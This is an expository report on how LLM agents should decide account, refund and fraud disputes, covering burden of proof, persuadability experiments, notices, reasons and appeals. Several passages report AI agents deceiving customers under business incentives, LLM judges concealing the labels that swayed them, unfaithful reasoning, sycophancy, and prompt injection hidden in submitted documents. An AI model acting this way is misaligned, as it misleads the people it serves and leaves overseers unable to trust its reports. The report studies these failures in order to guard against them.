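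Banks' compliance is uneven, though nobody publishes an overall rate. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that three of the largest banks had reimbursed 38% of the money customers disputed as unauthorised on the payment network Zelle in 2023, down from 62% in 2019. Some of the refusals to reimburse will have been correct. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, ordered the company behind Cash App to pay up to $120 million to users and a $55 million penalty, partly for investigating disputes poorly.

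Federal enforcement then weakened. The CFPB had sued the same three banks and Zelle's operator in December 2024 but dropped the case in March 2025. New York's attorney general sued the operator that August. Banks still have these duties in 2026, but customers now depend more on states and their own lawsuits to enforce them.

### Who loses if the evidence settles nothing

Regulation E puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records and can better absorb a mistake. In accusations of fraud, that side is the deployer, which is also the one that wants to take something away. The deployer should therefore have to prove its accusation, and a failure to reply should never count as proof.

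The table applies this to the main kinds of dispute. These are recommendations, and the law in a particular place may differ.

| What the agent has to decide | Who loses if the evidence settles nothing | How sure the agent must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to penalise someone for fraud | The deployer | Well above "more likely than not", with some evidence of intent |
| Whether to recover an overpayment without alleging fraud | The deployer | More likely than not |
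| Whether a customer authorised a payment | The bank | More likely than not |
| Whether to pay a new claim | The claimant, once the deployer has checked the records it can get itself | More likely than not |
| Who should control a disputed account | Whoever relies on the disputed change | More likely than not |

Someone claiming a new payment usually has to show that they qualify, because they know their own circumstances best and the deployer can't investigate everyone from scratch. This is reasonable as long as the deployer doesn't demand documents it already has.

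The last row is the most debatable. It is fairer to start from the last arrangement that nobody disputes, which in the shop's case had the founder's address on the account. The former partner then has to show that there was an agreement, which is easier than the founder showing that there wasn't. Platforms will be tempted to favour whoever holds the account now, since that avoids having to act, but here it would reward the disputed change, which is only four days old. Starting from the undisputed arrangement can still be unfair to someone with a real but unwritten agreement, such as a partner who paid cash for the account on a handshake. If the partner had run the account openly for two years before the founder complained, the starting point should be the partner's control, and the founder should have to prove the fraud.

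The platform can also avoid much of the difficulty by deciding only whether the founder agreed to the change, which is all it needs to know to restore the founder's address. It doesn't need to decide whether the partner meant to cheat anyone, just as Michigan could have recovered an overpayment without calling the person a fraudster.

### How sure the agent has to be

The right standard of proof depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Let p be the probability that the person committed fraud, F the loss from wrongly finding fraud, and M the loss from wrongly missing it. A finding of fraud does less expected harm than no finding when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

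p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, the "more likely than not" standard that courts use in most civil cases. In Cahoo's case, a wrongful finding would have cost her $35,475 ($7,095 plus $28,380). If a wrongful clearance would have cost the state $7,095, the threshold is 35,475 ÷ 42,570, or 83%. US courts have an intermediate standard for serious civil accusations, "clear and convincing evidence", which fits a figure like that. This calculation leaves out the distress of a false accusation, which would raise the threshold, and the value of deterring fraud, which would lower it.

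A deployer can't apply this standard just by telling an agent to find fraud only if it is 83% sure. An LLM's stated confidence may have little to do with how often it is right, so the deployer would need to compare the two on cases with known answers before relying on it. It is safer to specify what evidence a finding needs. For a penalty, an action gate could require proof that the accusation reached the person, a record that someone considered any reply, and at least one piece of evidence about intent that did not come from the detector. A forged payslip or a second false statement after a clear warning would count as evidence of intent, but a mismatch between two databases wouldn't.

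### When the agent may say "undetermined"

An LLM agent should be allowed to say that the evidence is inconclusive. If it has to choose between "fraud" and "not fraud", it will make some findings that the evidence doesn't support. But a finding of "undetermined" doesn't end the dispute, and a claimant whose case stays undetermined for a year has in effect lost it.

An agent should be able to leave a case open only if it can name evidence that might settle it, who has that evidence, and a date by which the case will close anyway. Until then, an interim measure, such as provisional credit or a hold on the account, limits the harm. If the evidence hasn't arrived by that date, the party with the burden of proof loses, or the case goes to a person who can question both sides. An agent that leaves a large share of its cases open probably lacks the tools or the authority to decide them.

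The record also has to show what is still uncertain. Suppose the former partner says there was a signed agreement but does not send it within the week allowed. The platform can restore the founder's address because the partner has not shown that the founder agreed. But it should not record that the partner committed fraud, because another agent may later treat that entry as fact and refuse the partner something else.

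## Hearing both sides

Two people hold most of the evidence that could settle the shop's dispute, so the platform has to hear from both. Lawyers call this rule *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side") and today usually treat it as a matter of fairness. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, note that the classical rule was equally about accuracy, because a decider who has heard everyone is more likely to be right. Both purposes require the decider to be open to persuasion. The former partner's reply is a formality if the agent has in effect accepted the founder's version before receiving it.

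### When only one person is in the chat

A support agent normally hears only from whoever opened the chat. If that were the founder, a log showing a recent change of address would seem to confirm the fraud. The platform therefore has to look for the other side every time, roughly like this:

1. Software, rather than the agent, lists everyone who would lose something if the request succeeded. For an account, that means the present holder and anyone whose contact details have recently disappeared from it.
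2. The platform writes to them at addresses that predate the dispute and sets a date for replies.
3. It shows each side what the other has submitted.
4. Each side can reply once, and the agent then decides only on material that both could answer.

Step 3 needs exceptions, because the founder's passport scan or home address could help a thief or a violent ex-partner. The platform can withhold the document and describe it ("the founder sent an identity document, and we checked it"). If even a description would be dangerous, the agent should decide without that item. Excluding it will sometimes help a dishonest party, but the platform can still use it to justify a short hold while looking for evidence it can share.

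Step 4 is harder for an agent than for a judge with a paper file. By the time the agent decides, its input may include a risk score, notes from old support tickets and forty messages from the founder. The simplest remedy is to use two agents. One talks to people and collects their evidence, and the other decides from a file that contains only what both sides have seen.

Separating the two jobs also helps because agents tend to settle too early. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* tested agents on simulated customer complaints and found that they often offered compensation before they understood the problem. Written guidance on procedure raised GPT-5's average score for fair handling from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 2.41 to 2.84. Adding case-based guidance to the procedural guidance removed most of the gain. GPT-5 was also the main grader, so its own scores may be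 biased, but Llama's improved by a similar amount.

### Rival advocates before an LLM judge

Suttle and Lillis write that a judge who never changes their mind gives nobody a real hearing, but one who always sides with the better arguer decides cases on the skill of the advocates. To see where LLMs fall between these extremes, they chose 15 appeals that had no agreed right answer because the human judges had split. Five came from US federal appeals courts, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court.

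GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 in all. Then 20 judge set-ups (various models, most of them at two levels of reasoning) read the facts and one argument for each side, always from different advocates, and named a winner.

The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so if the arguments made no difference, each advocate should win about half the time. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of n trials against each other, the judge's persuadability is

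|m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

If GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 72 trials out of 100, the judge's score is (72 − 28) ÷ 200 = 0.22, which is how far the win rate is from 50%. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. The lowest scores are less impressive than they look, because the formula counts any gap as positive, and a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 with 100 trials per pair.

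The table shows most models at their higher reasoning setting, and GPT-5-nano at both settings. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the judge first decided without arguments, then read only GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result.

| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Winner changes when the order is reversed | Changes its answer after a one-sided argument | Same, when also shown its first answer |
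| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro after the first column) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 87% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 22% | 44% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85% | 27% | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 72% | 31% | 70% | 53% |
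| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 31% | 72% | 78% |

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was hard to persuade because it could not tell a good argument from a bad one. It changed its answer in 58% of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the parties, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A deployer who looked only at the first column might therefore mistake it for the most independent judge. The larger closed models were also fairly hard to persuade, but they mostly held their position against a one-sided argument too, which suggests that they were forming their own view of the case.

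For the best models, the order effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. Two runs under identical conditions could therefore disagree up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so the 11% of its answers that changed when the order was swapped may be due to randomness. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives at most 6%, but 18% changed, so order does seem to matter for that model. Running each case twice in the same order would have been a cleaner comparison.

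The one-sided results matter most for a support desk. Four of the models in the table changed their answer in over 80% of trials after hearing from one side. The strong models did much better, but the experiment gave them a neutral summary of the facts. Even an agent with good judgment won't know that there may be a signed agreement if it has never contacted the partner.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's last two figures show that it gave way five times as often when the argument came as a user's reply to the model's earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. An agent puts itself in the same position if it tells the founder "the transfer looks valid to us" and then waits for a response. It shouldn't give one side a provisional view that the other side can't see and answer.

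These were hard questions of law, while most account disputes are about facts. The researchers had no human judges for comparison, and skilled advocates presumably sway human judges too. The models tested are about a year old, so a deployer should repeat the test on its own model before relying on the figures.

### Legal content or style

Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that the stronger advocates won by raising better points, which would be reassuring. When a model argued against a copy of itself and only one of the two had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, the informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups. But it won only 51% to 68% of the time, and just one of the eight results was statistically significant by itself. Persuadability was also usually higher in US cases, where models have more legal knowledge to draw on, than in Irish ones.

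Other results suggest that the judges were also responding to something else. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments and, like the judge models, rated GPT-5.1 highest. Neither put GPT-4o last, though the judge models consistently did. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so they are an unreliable standard. The number of arguments mattered to some judges. The Qwen models favoured the side that made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

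*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences in preference among 21 models that compared pairs of chatbot answers on 87 qualities. The study used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to each quality. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A party who learned which model a platform used could write to suit that model's preferences.

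### Parties with their own AI

Parties can have an LLM write their case. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 came out about eighteen months apart, so a founder with a current model could have a real advantage over a partner with an old one. LLMs could also narrow the gap between people who can afford a lawyer and people who can't. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter*, smaller companies and self-represented parties make up nearly 40% of its commercial and construction cases.

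A platform could offer both sides the same drafting assistant and limit the length of submissions so that neither side wins by writing more. But a claimant has good reason not to rely on the platform's assistant when the platform is the opponent, as in a refund dispute. Real advocates may also behave worse than the ones in the experiment, which had instructions to stay faithful to the facts. If an LLM invents evidence, such as a helpful message from the founder, the founder can expose it only if the platform shows them the message.

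A party can also try to instruct the deciding agent by hiding text in a document, such as white letters on a white page. In 2025 Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, found 17 research papers with hidden text telling AI reviewers to praise them. The partner's "signed agreement" could contain a line telling the agent to restore the new address. Telling the agent to ignore such lines helps, but not reliably. It is safer to extract all the text the agent will read and show it to the other side, which has an incentive to report suspicious lines. The agent should also have no tools, so that a planted instruction can at worst produce a wrong finding, which still has to pass the action gate.

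### Who writes the judge's instructions

A human judge with a financial interest in a case has to step aside. An LLM has no money at stake, but it follows the deployer's instructions. The bank prompt described earlier, which asked an agent to protect profitability and resolve issues fairly, would disqualify a human judge. Less obvious instructions, such as "avoid unnecessary payouts" or "retain high-value advertisers", can have the same effect.

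Parties have no good legal way to challenge this kind of bias. US courts can overturn an arbitrator's award for bias, but Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, argues that words like "partiality" and "corruption" in the Federal Arbitration Act assume a human arbitrator. If so, a party could not use them against an AI. This is one reason he concludes that the Act, as written, doesn't allow courts to enforce awards made by AI alone. He also doubts that a hearing before an AI is meaningful, because no mind considers the arguments. The experiment with rival advocates partly answers that objection, because the models did respond to arguments, though sometimes to the wrong things in them.

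A deployer can do much to keep the parties' commercial value from influencing decisions without waiting for the law. The deciding agent's instructions should contain only the rule, the burden and standard of proof, and the procedure. Staff who manage refunds or advertising revenue shouldn't be able to edit those instructions. The deployer can also rerun a sample of cases with the parties' commercial value swapped to see whether any results change.

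When the deployer is a party to the dispute, clean instructions are not enough, because the deployer also chose the rule and the model and keeps most of the records. The claimant then needs a way to have a person outside that department reverse the decision. In the shop's case, the platform has less to gain from either result, unless one side spends more on advertising.

### What the countermeasures cost

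The cheapest protection against order effects is to run each case twice, with the order of the parties swapped, and act only if both runs agree. The second run costs very little, but resolving the disagreements costs more. If the agent changes its answer in 18% of hard disputes, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and a human review costs $15, then 180 of every 1,000 such disputes would go to a person, at a total cost of $2,700. Agreement between the runs is weak evidence by itself that the decision is correct, because two coin flips match half the time and a better advocate can win in both orders.

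A fixed evidence form gives both sides the same questions and the same space to answer them. The questions might cover whether the parties discussed a transfer, when they did, and what each of them wrote down. The agent makes a separate finding on each answer, and a fixed rule combines the findings. Cao and colleagues provide some support for this. Even when two models chose different winners, they agreed on the separate qualities in 85.9% of comparisons. Fitting the weights to outside labels, instead of using each model's own weights, raised agreement with those labels from 66% to 72%. But when models chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time, and disputes depend on facts. A form can also leave out what its designer didn't foresee, such as a handshake deal paid for in cash, so it needs an open box at the end, even though that leaves some room for rhetoric.

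The platform could also have another model restate both cases in the same plain style before the deciding agent reads them. This should reduce the advantage of polished writing, though Suttle and Lillis didn't test it. The restatement may also drop a crucial detail, or make a strong case sound as ordinary as a weak one. The American Arbitration Association's *AAAi Standards for AI in ADR* state that automated summaries must never overshadow an arbitrator's first-hand examination of the material. The deciding agent should therefore have the originals as well, although this restores some of the effect of style.

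Read-back deals with the risk of a bad summary by having the agent show each party its account of their case and ask them to correct it. This adds another round of waiting. Parties will also use it to add new arguments, which the other side must then have a chance to answer.

### Read-back in the AAA's arbitration system

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has built read-back into its AI arbitrator for construction disputes, which it launched in November 2025. Mayer Brown explains the reason for it: parties often feel that the arbitrator didn't properly understand their evidence or arguments. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case goes as follows:

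1. The claimant files the claim and pays $2,500. The other party has 10 business days to agree to the process and respond.
2. The claimant submits evidence and arguments, the other party answers, and the claimant may reply. Each has 10 business days, with one extension of five. The case continues if someone misses a turn, but closes if the claimant submits nothing and there is no counterclaim.
3. The AI summarises each party's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties comment on the summaries.
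4. The AI drafts an award. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite it, and issues the final version within five business days of the deadline for comments.

The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only what the parties submitted. The AI selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's list. The human arbitrator must disclose any ties to either side, and if a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the AI appoints someone else. The rules give parties no similar way to object to the AI.

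According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties can correct the AI's summary of what they said, but they never see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. After the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. There is a case for withholding the draft, since the losing side would use it to argue everything again, and some models change their answers too easily when challenged. Showing the draft to both sides at once, with a short limit on comments, would reduce those risks and catch more mistakes.

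How far a human arbitrator may rely on AI is unsettled. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. In the US, a claimant accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute with the games company Valve. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), a federal court dismissed that case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the alleged use of ChatGPT.

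There are few results to judge the system by. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that it had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The AAA advertises cases that are 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, and calls these early results. Quinn Emanuel quotes similar figures while reporting no awards, so they probably began as estimates. Bloomberg Government cites another AAA figure, a fall from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, but parties who use all the time the rules allow would need eight weeks just to exchange documents.

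The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also says in its *MAICON 2025 Highlights* that mapping out the issues this way can make parties feel heard. That is plausible, but a party can also feel heard by an agent that copies their corrections into the summary and then ignores them when deciding. To find out whether read-back improves decisions, the AAA or any other deployer could rerun decided cases with the uncorrected summaries and count how many results change.

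## Giving notice and reasons

The platform has to write to the former partner at least twice, first when the founder alleges fraud and again when the agent has decided. Each notice should include enough detail for the partner to reply.

| Element | Before the decision | After the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allegation or finding | What the founder says happened | What the platform found, and what it could not establish |
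| Evidence | The log entry and the founder's message | Everything the decision relied on, from both sides |
| Rule | The term of service that will decide the case | The same term, and how it applies |
| Effect and date | What may happen to the account, and any hold on it now | What changes, and when |
| Route and deadline | How to reply, and by when | How to appeal, and by when |
| Use of AI | An AI agent will decide | An AI agent decided, and whether a person checked |

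A platform's standard message might contain almost none of this:

> We noticed activity on your account that may not comply with our terms. To keep our community safe, we have updated your account settings. Thank you for your understanding.

The partner would have to guess that "updated your account settings" means losing the account. A better notice of the same decision, with invented details, would be:

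> On 18 March at noon we will restore the founder's recovery email on the Fern & Clay account. After that, you will not be able to reset its password from your address. You changed the recovery email on 2 March, and we could not establish that the founder agreed to this. We have not found that you committed fraud. We relied on our log of the change, the founder's message of 6 March and your message of 7 March, and we attach all three. You wrote that you and the founder had signed an agreement. We asked you to send it by 14 March but have not received it. Under section 4 of our terms, anyone who relies on a disputed change must show that the previous holder agreed to it. An AI agent made this decision, and no employee has reviewed it. If you think it is wrong, you can reply by 14 April and a person will look at the case again. The signed agreement or any message in which the founder discusses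 the transfer would help.

The partner now knows which document is missing and doesn't have to use the reply to deny a fraud that nobody found. A good notice is useless if it goes unread, as could happen with Michigan's online fraud questionnaires. The platform should therefore start the deadline only once a message has reached the partner.

### What to change, or how to object

When a bank refuses someone a loan, they may accept the decision and want to know what to change before applying again, which researchers call recourse. Or they may think the bank made a mistake and want to know how to show it, which is contestation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse is cooperative, while contestation sets the person against an organisation that may prefer its mistakes to stay hidden.

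A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result, such as "you would have got the loan if your income were $5,000 higher". The EU's Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Counterfactual explanations work well for recourse if the person can act on them, but a job applicant can't act on being told that they would have been hired if they were three years younger.

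Counterfactual explanations work less well for contesting a decision. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. If the bank told her which ratio would have been low enough, she could calculate that hers already was. But the software might pick a counterfactual that doesn't mention the ratio, and then she wouldn't discover the error. Showing Aisha her record is simpler and more reliable.

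Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and the organisation can choose which one to give. Kenji might have got a job either with one more year of experience or if he were white. The employer would rather tell him the first, but he needs the second to complain of discrimination. The employer can't easily solve this by testing every counterfactual, because a model may reject someone only for a combination of characteristics, and ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,023 combinations to test.

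*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) raises the more basic objection that an explanation can reveal an error without giving a reason to reverse the decision it explains. Suppose a bank refuses someone who earns $40,000 and explains that it would have approved them at $40,100. If two such similar people deserve the same answer, either the refusal or the approval is wrong, and the explanation doesn't show which. The paper proves similar results for two other popular methods of explaining models.

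### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people access to three kinds of evidence instead:

- Wrong data. People should see the facts that the model used about them, and be able to test what it would have decided with the correct ones.
- Evidence that the model never considered, such as earlier drafts from a student accused of cheating.
- Disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, and other choices would have produced models that are just as accurate overall but decide some cases differently.

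The third can be put as a number. If 70 of 100 equally good models refuse a loan and 30 approve it, at least 30 of them are wrong about this applicant, whichever answer is right. So a bank that picks one arbitrarily has at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one. Agreement among all 100 models wouldn't show that they are right, because they may share the same mistake.

Huang and Grote keep counterfactuals but let the affected person choose them. Kenji could ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the kinds of mistakes the model makes. Unlimited questions could reveal other people's data or let someone copy the model. Huang and Grote want people to have enough information to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that justifies reversing the decision. A notice should aim for Huang and Grote's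 lower standard, since the partner can gather more once a review has started.

Both proposals were designed for models with a fixed list of inputs, such as income and debt. An LLM agent can read whatever people send, so the partner can upload an agreement without waiting for someone to add a field for it. "What if" questions are riskier when two people are in dispute, because a dishonest partner could ask whether a certain text message from the founder would change the result, and then forge it. The platform should let both people correct and add facts, but leave the "what if" questions to a reviewer.

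Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out objections to the decider's own rules. In 2021, Henin and Le Métayer had proposed a framework in which people contest a decision by appealing to norms and justifications. Their tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think it is hard to use, because someone must first write out all the norms in formal logic and rank the strength of the arguments. No platform's terms are that complete. Even so, a notice that quotes the rule lets the partner argue that the rule doesn't apply, for instance because they had run the account openly for two years.

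Alfrink and colleagues use "contestability" more broadly, to cover human intervention that protects against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate or unjust automated decisions. Huang and Grote prefer the narrower meaning because people need different information to judge a whole system than to challenge one decision. For example, the platform's overall error rate would help a regulator more than it would help the partner.

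### Stated reasons and actual reasons

All of this assumes that the reasons in the notice had something to do with the decision, and an LLM's stated reasons may not.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two answers and explain why. They gave the answers false labels, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the date labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the "newer" answer, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing shifted by 71 points, and its explanations didn't mention the date either. Qwen3-235B did mention the date in 57% of its explanations on factual questions, and its choices still shifted by 32 points. In an earlier experiment, *The Silent Judge* (2025),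 the models attributed their choices to qualities such as clarity and completeness instead of the labels.

Those models are old, but there is evidence of related problems in newer ones. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether the steps in 16 models' written reasoning were necessary for their answers. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, the steps were necessary less than 18% of the time. They were necessary more often in some models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, such as o4-mini. One of the tasks was judging whether a film review was positive, which a model can probably do without any steps. Unnecessary reasoning therefore isn't always false, but a reviewer who checks it isn't checking what produced the answer.

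A model can also discuss a document without following it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning of models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source. On the sources it calls "opposing", a Claude Sonnet model justified departing from the source in 65% of cases, for example by calling it misinformation. When GPT-4o failed, it mostly departed from the source without comment. The study considers the first pattern more dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible to anyone monitoring it. For the former partner, though, a silent departure is worse, because they can't respond to the agent's suspicion that the signed agreement is forged unless the agent mentions it.

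Rerunning a case with one fact changed can test a stated reason. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such tests in *Would this change your answer?*. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model. A full investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1 to $2. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve predictions of what a change would do, so for now they can't replace the experiments.

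The platform could check any contested account decision at that price. If removing the log entry doesn't change the result, the entry probably wasn't the reason, unless the other evidence was enough by itself.

### Tying reasons to the evidence

Instead of asking the agent to explain its decision afterwards, a deployer can have it write the reasons first:

1. The agent makes a finding on each question and quotes the passage that supports it.
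2. Software checks that each passage really appears in the logged evidence, and locks the findings.
3. A separate run of the model decides the case from the locked findings and the rule alone.
4. Software builds the notice from the same findings and the text of the rule.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a similar method on LLMs that compared summaries of documents. The LLM judge wrote notes with cited passages, then had to score the summaries from those notes without editing them. Irrelevant labels influenced its choices and explanations much less than under ordinary judging. Comparing summaries is easier than deciding who is telling the truth, so a deployer would need to repeat the test on disputes.

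With this method, the run that decides can't rely on case material that is missing from the notice. The weak point is now the first step, where the agent could quote the founder's denial but leave out a message in which the founder discussed the transfer. Software wouldn't catch this omission, but the partner probably would if the notice includes the findings and the original messages.

An agent's written reasons may justify its decision without showing what caused it. Human judges' written reasons have the same limitation, and courts accept this because an appeal can test whether the reasons support the result. That test is good enough when the evidence clearly favours one side. When the evidence could support either side, an agent might always favour the bigger advertiser and still give sound reasons in every notice, and only a comparison of many cases would reveal the pattern.

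### Agents that mislead customers

An agent may also give a customer a false reason after it has correctly identified what the customer is owed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models on 112 cases in eight areas of customer service, including refunds, billing disputes and health insurance. Each model first answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed. It then dealt with a simulated customer under one of three conditions: no conflicting incentive, a private business goal that favoured refusing, or an instruction to deny the claim and give a false explanation. The main results cover only cases where the customer was owed something and the model had answered the first question correctly.

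The table shows how often some of the models made a false claim. The ranges cover customers who started with low, medium and high trust in the agent.

| Model | Business goal only | Told to deceive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36–38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36–39% | 84–88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |
| Average of all 18 | 24–25% | 69% |

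Without a conflicting incentive, no model with reported figures had a false-claim rate above 2.1%, so the business goal accounts for nearly all of the false claims in the middle column. In about a third of the conversations with a false claim under a business goal, the agent also told the customer about the remedy they were owed, which is less serious than a flat denial.

In one conversation, Kimi-K2.5 had instructions to deceive a customer who had already received a refund and still wanted to dispute the charge. It told the customer that the system would automatically reject a dispute, and called this "a technical limitation". The customer was owed nothing more, so the refusal was correct, but the agent had invented the limitation.

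Simulated customers who trusted the agent caught fewer false claims. With the 11 models that deceived most under a business goal, low-trust customers caught 72% of the false claims and high-trust customers caught 32%. Real people's rates will differ, but someone who trusts a platform is presumably also less likely to check its notices.

Most of the false claims involved made-up or misstated company policy. Having software copy the rule from the official text into the notice, as in step 4 above, would remove much of the opportunity for such claims. The ban on business goals in the deciding agent's instructions should also cover any other agent that writes to the parties.

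### Who answers for a false statement

In November 2022, just after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused the claim because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that explained this.

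In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

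Moffatt won because the airline was careless, and because Moffatt reasonably relied on the false statement and lost money as a result. If the platform's agent told the former partner they had 60 days to appeal, but the platform closed the case after 30, the partner could make a similar argument. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is easy to apply elsewhere.

US law generally gives people less protection when the bad advice comes from the government. As Ho and colleagues explain, someone who fails to apply for a benefit because an official wrongly said they were ineligible usually can't hold the agency to that advice. The Supreme Court reasons that officials' mistakes should not cost public money, and that Congress, not the courts, decides how to spend it. A federal appeals court made an exception in 1997 for a taxpayer whom the tax authority had misled over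 a decade, but other courts have almost never followed it. Ho and colleagues knew of no such US case about a government chatbot, and thought courts would probably reject one.

The same mistake could therefore lose a company money but leave a benefit claimant without their benefits. When Ho and colleagues tested Florida's unemployment chatbot, it correctly stated that a worker must have earned 1.5 times their highest quarter's wages, but then concluded that $7,000 was too little for someone whose best quarter was $3,000. That person needed only $4,500. An agency can't pay benefits that the law doesn't allow, but where it has discretion over deadlines, it can promise to honour any date that its agent gives a claimant.

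## Setting up an appeal

The platform promised in its notice that if the former partner replied by 14 April, a person would look at the case again. To keep that promise, the platform has to decide beforehand who may appeal, what happens to the account in the meantime, what the reviewer may consider and who makes the final decision.

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human after killing* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that she could reach only Meta's AI chatbots, which didn't resolve the problem. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites CBC's reporting that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal, barred her from appealing again and never told her which rule she had broken. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription she expected to include human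 support, but got another chatbot.

Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was wrong. Ault suspects a hacker because she found a record of suspicious login attempts. If someone did break in and post forbidden material, the account had broken the rules, and only evidence from outside the original file could clear her. A review that ends within minutes leaves no time to collect that evidence.

Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, that people whom Meta bans by mistake often can appeal only to more AI. Meta restored some US accounts that month after The New York Times asked about them.

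### Who can appeal, and for how long

Whoever loses should be able to appeal, and in the shop's dispute that could be either person. An absent party needs more than the right to appeal. If the platform's warnings never reached the former partner, the partner would learn of the dispute only when their password stopped working. The platform should then hear the case from the beginning, instead of asking the partner to find a mistake in a decision they had no part in.

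The platform could accept appeals only from people who lose something specific, such as access they can show they had. Each additional person who can appeal can delay when the winner can rely on the result, and a stranger could use an appeal to harass an owner or find out what is in the file. The platform should still let people who qualify appoint a helper, as US health insurers do when they let a doctor appeal for a patient. A helper could be an impostor, so the platform should confirm the appointment through an address it already has.

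A short appeal deadline favors the winner over people who find out late or have to look for old papers. Michigan gave people accused of fraud 30 days to appeal, while the EU's Digital Services Act gives platform users at least six months. For the shop, a reasonable compromise is 30 days from the day a message reached the partner, or six months if the partner can show that no message arrived.

The platform needs a deadline too, and Abiri includes published timelines in what he calls a credible second look. If the deployer is the opponent, the rule can be that it loses if it misses its deadline. In a dispute between two users, that rule would punish the founder for the platform's delay. In such disputes, a missed deadline should instead send the case to a senior employee.

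### Whether the decision waits

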